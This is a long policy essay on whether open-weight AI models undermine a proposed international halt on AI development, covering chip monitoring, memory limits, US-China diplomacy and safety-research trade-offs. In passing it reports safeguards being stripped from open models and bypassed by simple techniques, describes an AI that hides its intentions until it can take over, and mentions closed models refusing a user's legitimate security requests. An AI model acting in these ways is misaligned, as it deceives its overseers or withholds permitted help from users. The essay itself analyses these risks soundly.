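Suppose, using invented numbers, that the frontier stops six months of progress short of the dangerous level *d*, and the best public model is six months behind the frontier, or 12 months short of *d*. If outsiders can add five months' worth of progress during a two-year pause, the pause works. If they can add 15 months' worth in 20 years, a 20-year halt fails, even though the public weights are the same. Someone who wants a long halt therefore has reason to oppose releases that someone who wants a short pause could accept.

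Nobody can know this deadline in advance, so the argument is hard to test. The same reasoning would have supported a halt at Llama 2 in 2023, and no open-weight model published since then is known to have come close to causing human extinction. Scher and colleagues would answer that governments should stop early because nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear. A run of harmless releases is weak evidence about a much more capable model, but the argument applies equally well in every year, so it gives a government little help in deciding when to halt.

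### What control of inference would involve

Controlling inference first requires knowing where the chips are. Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. It would also give the coalition's technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, updated at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified that they had been destroyed.

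Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

Scher and colleagues designed these rules mainly to catch training, which is easier to recognise than running a model because it needs much faster connections between chips. To control a dangerous public model, inspectors would have to find out which model a chip was running, and perhaps what the model was working on. Comparing files with the published weights would miss altered copies. AI companies already monitor how customers use their services, but inspectors would have to do this in other people's buildings, with data that the owners want to keep private. Scher and colleagues do not know how difficult this monitoring would be, and they warn that it might become impossible if models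 keep improving before an agreement begins.

Chips could eventually do some of the reporting automatically. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that resist tampering by a capable state, and they think owners could then retrofit existing chips in one or two years. Until then, inspectors would need to be on site, and any chips they could not verify would have to be switched off. A MIRI fellowship announcement still lists as an open question whether today's chips, perhaps with video surveillance, could be secure enough for remote checks.

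Cloud companies would also have to identify their customers and refuse to run banned models, because a customer can rent chips without owning any. The draft would let people in countries outside the agreement rent monitored chips, but Scher and colleagues say the coalition could withdraw that access. According to MIRI, countries with few chips of their own would then be unable to run the best existing models at a competitive cost.

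### How much memory a large model needs

Inspectors would struggle to find small users, but those users face another obstacle, which is memory. Moonshot gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion weights and their format as MXFP4, which uses 4 bits per weight. Loading them takes

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes. The format also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every block of 32 weights, which raises the total to about 1.49 terabytes. Sixteen H100s hold only 1.28 terabytes, so K3 does not fit on the largest cluster of H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. It needs at least 19 of them, and more to leave room for the text it is working on.

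This protection depends on the choice of chip. The draft counts operations per second and ignores memory, which Scher and colleagues consider less important. That is reasonable for training, but a model has to fit in memory to run at a useful speed. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market, has 96 gigabytes of memory but does only about 15% as many operations per second as an H100. A cluster of 107 H20s would stay just under the draft's limit and hold about 10.3 terabytes, enough for six copies of K3. Newer chips also weaken the limit. Six of Nvidia's B300s hold about 1.7 terabytes and count as about 14 H100s if officials go by 16-bit speed. Governments could fix this by limiting a cluster's memory as well.

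They could not easily limit ordinary server memory, which is slower but can also hold the weights. K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, so the computer has to read about 52 gigabytes to produce one. With server memory that delivers 500 gigabytes a second, the upper limit is

500 ÷ 52 ≈ 9.6 tokens a second.

A server that read the model's weights from a solid-state drive at 10 gigabytes a second would take about five seconds per token. Its computing capacity would be far below the draft's limit.

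A slow copy is more useful for some dangerous purposes than for others. At 9.6 tokens a second, K3 could write about 830,000 tokens a day, which is plenty for someone who wants advice on a single attack. AI research takes many copies working at once and chips for experiments. Controlling inference would therefore work better against a secret attempt at self-improvement, which worries halt advocates most, than against a lone criminal.

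Smaller models weaken the memory limit further. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 takes up about half a terabyte, according to All Things How's *Kimi K2.6*, so seven H100s can hold it. People can also distill a large model into a smaller one that keeps some of its abilities. The training computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling threefold a year. If half of that saving, in multiplicative terms, comes from smaller models, the memory needed falls by a factor of √3 ≈ 1.7 a year. A model as capable as K3 would then fit on a 24-gigabyte home graphics card after

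log(1,400 ÷ 24) ÷ log(√3) ≈ 7.4 years.

This is only a rough guess, and restrictions on research would slow the trend. But a government planning a 20-year halt could not count on memory limits to keep capable models off home computers.

### A halt to chip production

Knaan Harpaz, a software executive, proposes in *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026) a halt to making and selling new AI chips for data centres used in training. He bases the case partly on open weights, arguing that however safe closed laboratories make their models, open models will match their abilities within months or at most a year and a half, and anyone can then remove the safeguards. He cites researchers who removed them from Meta's Llama 3 70B in under an hour for less than $2.50. Since nobody can control software once it is public, he wants governments to control hardware. A leading chip factory costs more than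 $20 billion, takes years to build and depends on machines made only by the Dutch company ASML, so it would be very hard to hide.

Existing data centres would keep running under the moratorium, but Knaan Harpaz still expects it to cost trillions of dollars and probably cause a recession. It would also disrupt weather modelling, medical imaging and other work that uses the same chips. He thinks waiting would make a halt even more expensive, because the economy depends more on AI investment each year. One reader replied that it was not obvious how much the cost was rising.

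The proposal does less about open weights than Knaan Harpaz suggests. People would keep the weights they had downloaded and the chips they had bought. Scher and colleagues make a similar objection to plans that track only new chips: the danger comes from the total number of unmonitored chips, and ending production does not reduce it quickly. Suppose 10% of chips fail each year and nobody replaces them. If better methods still cut the computation needed threefold a year, the remaining chips could do

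0.9 × 3 = 2.7

times as much useful training after one year. A moratorium on chips would therefore need restrictions on research too. Knaan Harpaz concedes that more efficient algorithms could make his proposal irrelevant, and so could models that improve by thinking longer on ordinary hardware.

The moratorium would do more to prevent future releases. Companies that want to publish stronger models need many chips, and Knaan Harpaz expects a shortage to hurt them more than it hurts the closed laboratories that already have big clusters. The shortage would slow the growth of *c* without any law about publication, though it would leave the closed laboratories ahead.

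It would also require less surveillance than MIRI's plan. Inspectors could concentrate on factories and their suppliers without examining what chip owners do. Under MIRI's plan, they would monitor data centres and interview researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse such powers, but argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would concentrate power far more.

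The draft would let the coalition's council cap annual chip production rather than ban it. A ban remains a fallback in case monitoring production and stopping smuggling prove infeasible. The main reason given for not banning production is that people can use the chips to run existing models safely. That reason would be much weaker if a public model became dangerous to run, because every new chip could then run it.

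### Acting on publication now

A limit on publication would be much easier to enforce. Perhaps a dozen developers release models large enough to matter, and officials would have to deal only with them and the sites that host their files, without counting chips or inspecting data centres. The limit would do nothing about weights that are already public, and closed laboratories could continue training. But a later halt would not also have to control public copies of the next, more capable models.

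It also works only if developers in every leading country obey it. Hall (2026) reported in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese open-weight models. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restrictions on American developers were unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere.

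| Measure | What governments would have to watch | What China would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Limit publication | About a dozen developers, and hosting sites | Make Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai keep their strongest new weights private |
| Stop chip production | Chip factories and their suppliers | Stop expanding its supply of AI chips while it is behind |
| Control inference | Large clusters and cloud companies | Register its chips and accept foreign inspectors |

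Knaan Harpaz thinks a freeze on chips would suit China because it would stop the American lead from growing, but China's leaders seem to disagree. Xi Jinping's main requests before the September summit included looser American controls on chip exports, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The United States and its allies could still deny China the best equipment without its consent, but China's own chip industry is growing.

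Inference control would require more trust than the other measures, and in return MIRI would give China an equal veto over the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that China's participation would extend a halt from about six months to a couple of years, even if the two countries enforced nothing elsewhere.

### Would China limit open release?

The Chinese government has sent mixed signals. In July 2026, officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Later that month, Xi called for encouraging open source, but in the same speech he asked for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two. Meanwhile,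 the Beijing Municipal Government was promoting K3 on an official website as the world's largest open-source model (*Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, 2026).

The clearest statement of policy so far favours publication. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to the commerce ministry's explanation, reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad. A company that published the technology as open source would get a licence automatically, in most cases as soon as it filed. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

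Such releases would still need a licence, even though approval would be automatic, so the ministry would presumably learn of them and could make approval harder later. The proposal would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology that helps find security flaws. A strong general model can do some of both. The ministry's explanation does not make clear whether publishing such a model would count as exporting the technology, and the answer could matter more to open-weight developers than the favourable rule on open source.

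Talks between the US and Chinese governments have come close to the subject of open weights, but no limit on them has been reported. After the Beijing summit in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would set up a protocol so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Taken literally, that aim rules out publishing the weights of any model the protocol covers. But Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, described the aim as keeping bad actors from exploiting the models, which could require only better security at closed laboratories.

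In September the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). This resembles part of the second stage of MIRI's path towards a full agreement, in which officials would open secure lines of communication and tell each other about large training runs. In the first stage, the two countries would promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin tracking its own chips. Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but his remarks, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), did not mention open weights. After the meeting, he announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military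 decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

Testing before release is the most promising of these topics for anyone who wants to limit open weights. Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), argues that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so any test has to come before release, and both governments would have to be willing to stop a release because of it.

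## Does opposing open weights help the case for a halt?

Even if open releases would undermine a halt, campaigning against them could hurt its advocates more than it helps them. It could turn possible supporters into opponents and take away things a halt needs, such as safety research. The political risk became easier to judge in July 2026, when American officials considered restricting Chinese models and much of the technology industry objected.

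### The quarrel of July 2026

Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration were again pressing for limits on Chinese models. One earlier idea would have let American companies host such models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had blocked every earlier attempt, but some of those officials had since left. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* reported that the options now included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

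The industry answered on 24 July with "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter organised by Microsoft. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies among the signatories, including OpenAI, which joined late. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they still oppose a ban. They argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure that could go wrong without outsiders noticing.

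Dario Amodei did not sign the letter. On 27 July he replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's. He thinks it doesn't matter whether that government publishes them, because the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret for its army. He wants controls on chips and distillation to counter this threat, and mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to guard against misuse and misalignment. He also rejected the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years.

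Iaso objected that such a policy amounts to a ban. This is largely right for the most capable models. A closed developer whose model can plan a cyberattack may still pass a safety test by training the model to refuse and by monitoring its customers. An open developer can rely on neither safeguard, so its model passes only if it cannot plan one. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, thinks this is unavoidable because no law can both deal with catastrophic risks and let anyone post any model on Hugging Face as long as it is open.

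The administration backed down after the outcry and turned to making American models more competitive. Its AI framework, published in August, lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for review but does not cover open ones, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

Hardly any of this debate over open weights was about a halt. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that officials in Washington were worried about Chinese models, most of which are open, and that nobody there was trying to ban open-weight models as such. In a separate letter published on 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it within days of OpenAI joining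 the letter in favour of open weights. Halt advocates who attacked open weights that week would have been attacking some potential allies.

### Scott Alexander's advice to stay out of the fight

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, fears a takeover by superintelligent AI but is neutral about open weights. In August 2026 he wrote that most AI safety organisations were quietly neutral too. He knew of none that made the subject central to its campaigning, though a few proposed policies that would happen to rule out open models. His description fits the recent proposals from MIRI and PauseAI better than the 2023 protest at Meta.

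One of his reasons is that open models trail closed ones by about six months, a lag within the range AISI gives for cyberattacks. If the closed laboratories learn to control their models, they will have those months to warn everyone else and prepare for an uncontrolled open equivalent.

Hacking has already provided a partial test of this. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, could build complete attacks about as well. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, 2026). Z.ai had held back the weights for two weeks to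 strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques still got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

Defenders did get a warning, and they used it. Blanco also reports that Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. This supports Alexander's view a little, but a month is a short time, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

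However, a halt that stopped only the leaders could remove the warning. The followers would catch up in about a year, and after that people could no longer see what was coming by studying a stronger model. Alexander's reassurance therefore applies only if there is no halt, or if the halt also covers open developers.

His other reasons are political. Citing the September 11 attacks, COVID and a recent incident at Hugging Face, he argues that the public resents having to prepare for a disaster but demands action once a small one has happened. He concludes that advocates should press for early action only where waiting for the first "foreshock" would be too late. He thinks this is true of superintelligence, because an AI clever enough to take over would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminal hacking might do billions of dollars of damage, but he thinks governments would then act. He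 expects the same of bioterrorism, because AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax mailing to be enough to bring a ban.

He concludes that an early campaign against open weights would "burn 100% of our political capital and goodwill and still fail". The events of July support his prediction of failure, because the industry stopped restrictions within weeks even though some officials already wanted them for their own reasons.

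Alexander does not object to good policies that incidentally damage open weights, as long as their supporters admit the damage. A halt on training that also applied to open developers would be such a policy, and its advocates would not need a separate campaign against releasing weights.

### What if the first serious harm comes too late?

Alexander names what he considers the strongest argument against his view. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the time when AI doubles its effects and the time when AI multiplies them a thousandfold. Suppose noticeable attacks happen independently at an average rate of *λ* a year, and this interval lasts *t* years. The chance of getting no warning is then

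e^(−*λt*).

If such an attack happens once every two years on average and the interval is one year, the chance of no warning is e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, so the world would probably get none. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. At three attacks a year, the chance of no warning falls to e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. Nobody knows the true rate. Alexander also expects hacking to alarm governments even if no biological attack comes first.

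A warning can also come before the catastrophe but too late to prevent it. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, argues that later improvements in safety may not undo dangerous abilities that are already public, since a biological weapon will be as deadly in 2035 as it is now. Alexander's plan therefore works only if the warning comes before anyone publishes the really dangerous model. Releases now follow one another quickly. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro would already have been public if criminals had first done serious harm with GLM-5.2 in mid-November 2026, five months after its release.

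An early incident does not always turn people against open models either. OpenAI accidentally attacked Hugging Face, which used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself after closed models failed to help. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* recounts this incident and describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused its author's own security requests. People who remember that a closed laboratory did the damage and an open model helped with the defence are unlikely to conclude that governments should restrict open weights.

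The most important claim for a halt in Alexander's essay comes at the end. He once opposed OpenAI's original plan for openness because he assumed that anyone with a model could become their own frontier laboratory. Today, he says, people can use an open model "but not improve upon it". Cursor did improve on Kimi K2.5, so this claim is too strong, although Cursor did not get past the frontier. If outsiders could take a published model to the level that a halt exists to prevent, open weights would be part of the takeover risk, and by Alexander's own test governments should not wait for a foreshock. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) makes the same argument against waiting for another warning shot, but about superintelligence in general. Whether that argument extends to open weights depends on premise 4.

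People who find both a ban and neutrality unsatisfactory have proposed a compulsory delay before developers publish a new model's weights. The forum post *Some thoughts on open-source AI* suggests one if open models look likely to catch up with closed ones. During the delay, people could use the model through its developer's service to improve their defences. The post favours a fixed period, so that officials and special interests could not drag it out.

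Delaying the release of open weights would also help a halt slightly. If open models trail closed ones by six months, a three-month delay would give governments nine months instead of six to agree on a halt before an open model matched the first dangerous closed one. A delay would be harder to attack as a ban, but Chinese developers would have to observe it too, and it would achieve little if governments did nothing with the extra time.

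### What safety researchers would lose

Advocates want a halt partly so that researchers have time to learn how to control AI. Some of that research needs a model's weights, which let researchers study the calculations inside the model, retrain it however they like, or work with a version that never refuses requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists help for research among the benefits of open weights.

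The researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to weigh these benefits in a 2025 post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*. He guessed that releasing open models capable of giving amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Most of that figure comes from a small added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. Since 0.1% of 30 million is only 30,000, his total implies either a chance nearer 0.3% or some allowance for worse pandemics.

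He nevertheless thought such releases probably did more good than harm, because they help outside safety research and make the public more aware of AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from that and other AI dangers at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. A year of open release would then offset its 100,000 deaths if it reduced the larger toll by

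100,000 ÷ 1,600,000,000 ≈ 0.006%.

If open release instead raised the risk of takeover by the same tiny proportion, for example by helping outsiders build more capable AI, it would double the harm. Greenblatt acknowledges that possibility but thinks the benefit is larger. Nobody has measured either effect, and differences this small may be impossible to measure.

Greenblatt also expected open weights to become harmful once models could speed up AI research significantly, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. METR's estimates suggest that the models inside Anthropic have probably passed that point, and open models are months behind. Even after that point, he doubted that campaigning against release would be worthwhile. Open weights are popular, opposing them would take a lot of resources, and he guessed that large companies and governments would probably not want to publish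 models that strong. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 two weeks after warning about the model's hacking ability, which gives some reason to doubt that guess.

One reader thought Greenblatt overestimated the research benefit. The reader found that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with versions of 8 or 32 billion weights. Greenblatt replied that people did use a 70-billion-weight Llama model and would move to larger ones, but he agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain. If the reader is right, limiting only the largest releases would do little harm to safety research.

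During a halt, researchers would still have the models already public, which would go out of date more slowly because the frontier would not be advancing. Researchers would mainly lack the weights of the best closed models. Greenblatt says the case for open weights would be much weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access, and a government able to enforce a halt could presumably require such access.

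The limits on training might get in researchers' way more than a limit on publication. By the usual rule of thumb, each of the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained for their study of data filtering took

6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 550 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP,

more than twice the amount at which MIRI's draft requires approval. Their later fine-tuning attacks would need none.

### Who gains when weights stay private?

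Many halt advocates distrust the frontier companies, but a ban on open weights would leave those companies in control of the best models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they help prevent concentrated power, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). During the July quarrel, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that those laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for a ban every three to five months. Amodei denied this for Anthropic in his statement.

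Gold makes a similar charge against the rules that a halt might use, such as computation thresholds and resident inspectors. He argues that the leading laboratories would help write them, because nobody else understands the technical details well enough. Each incident would add another rule, and the cost of compliance would keep smaller rivals out. This is a serious objection to a licensing regime that lets the leaders keep training, but it is weaker against a halt, which would stop them first. The worst arrangement for anyone who fears those companies would be a ban on open weights with no halt, because the companies would keep training while their rivals lost a way to compete.

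That arrangement would suit some people who worry about superintelligence. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, criticises "plan C", an option that Alexander wants to keep open. Under this plan, safety-minded companies would get as far ahead as they could, pause just before their AI became truly dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. They would release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin thinks this differs more in tone than in substance from openly nationalist plans to win the race, since in both a small group decides it can be trusted with the most powerful AI. He sympathises with open-weight developers in China and elsewhere.

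Plan C needs a long lead, which a ban on open weights would help provide. People who want a particular company to win the race could therefore support the same ban as people who want to stop the race. Halt advocates can set themselves apart by supporting limits on release only as part of a halt that also binds the closed laboratories.

A halt on training would preserve much of the existing concentration in the AI industry. If companies could keep selling the models they already had, the current leaders would keep the best ones and nobody could lawfully overtake them. That might be tolerable for two years, but over 20 years it would need some remedy, such as price controls or guaranteed access. Alexander thinks that people can stay independent of the AI companies without open weights, but that the ways to do it are "fewer and harder".

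### Where would the users go?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open models without offering an alternative would move their use to places nobody supervises. Organisations would use unapproved tools, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers beyond the reach of Western rules. He is especially concerned about poorer countries, which cannot train large models and can only adapt what others publish. One study he cites found 49 cloud regions with AI chips in China and the United States, and 52 in the rest of the world.

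His evidence is indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months, which shows that people evade controls on chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations suspected or had proof that staff were using public AI tools their employers had prohibited. Neither shows what happens when a government restricts open weights. The movement of banned image models from Civitai to Hugging Face is more relevant, but those models already existed and were easy to copy.

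Gomes also compares weights to encryption software, which the United States failed to keep from spreading in the 1990s, and contrasts both with centrifuges, which inspectors can find. The comparison with encryption works well for weights that are already public, but less well for the next frontier model. A programmer could write encryption software from published methods, while only a few companies can afford to train such a model, so a restriction before publication has to control those companies rather than every copy.

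For a halt, the loss of supervision matters most if it hides large training projects. A business that runs a forbidden model on its own server may concern the police, but it doesn't bring superintelligence closer. A project on Cursor's scale would probably need at least 1,000 chips whether or not publication was legal. Displacement is therefore a stronger objection to restrictions aimed at misuse than to those meant to support a halt. It still has some force against the latter, because a ban on hosting would drive customers away from cloud companies that could report suspicious work.

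Gomes argues that displacement may cancel the benefit of restrictions where governments provide no alternative, not that restrictions always fail. His preferred alternative is to build controls into chips. The chips would keep signed records of training runs above a certain size and would need their permission to operate renewed periodically. He admits that existing chips would remain outside the system for years. He also admits that governments could abuse the system to suppress research or punish opponents, so he wants several parties to approve any shutdown.

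One of Gomes's rules would tie the most capable models to approved chips to prevent unauthorised copying. Nobody could then freely download and run a frontier model, even though he presents his plan as a way to keep AI open. His signed records would also give inspectors much of the information MIRI wants them to have, so people who disagree about banning open weights could still support the same controls on chips.
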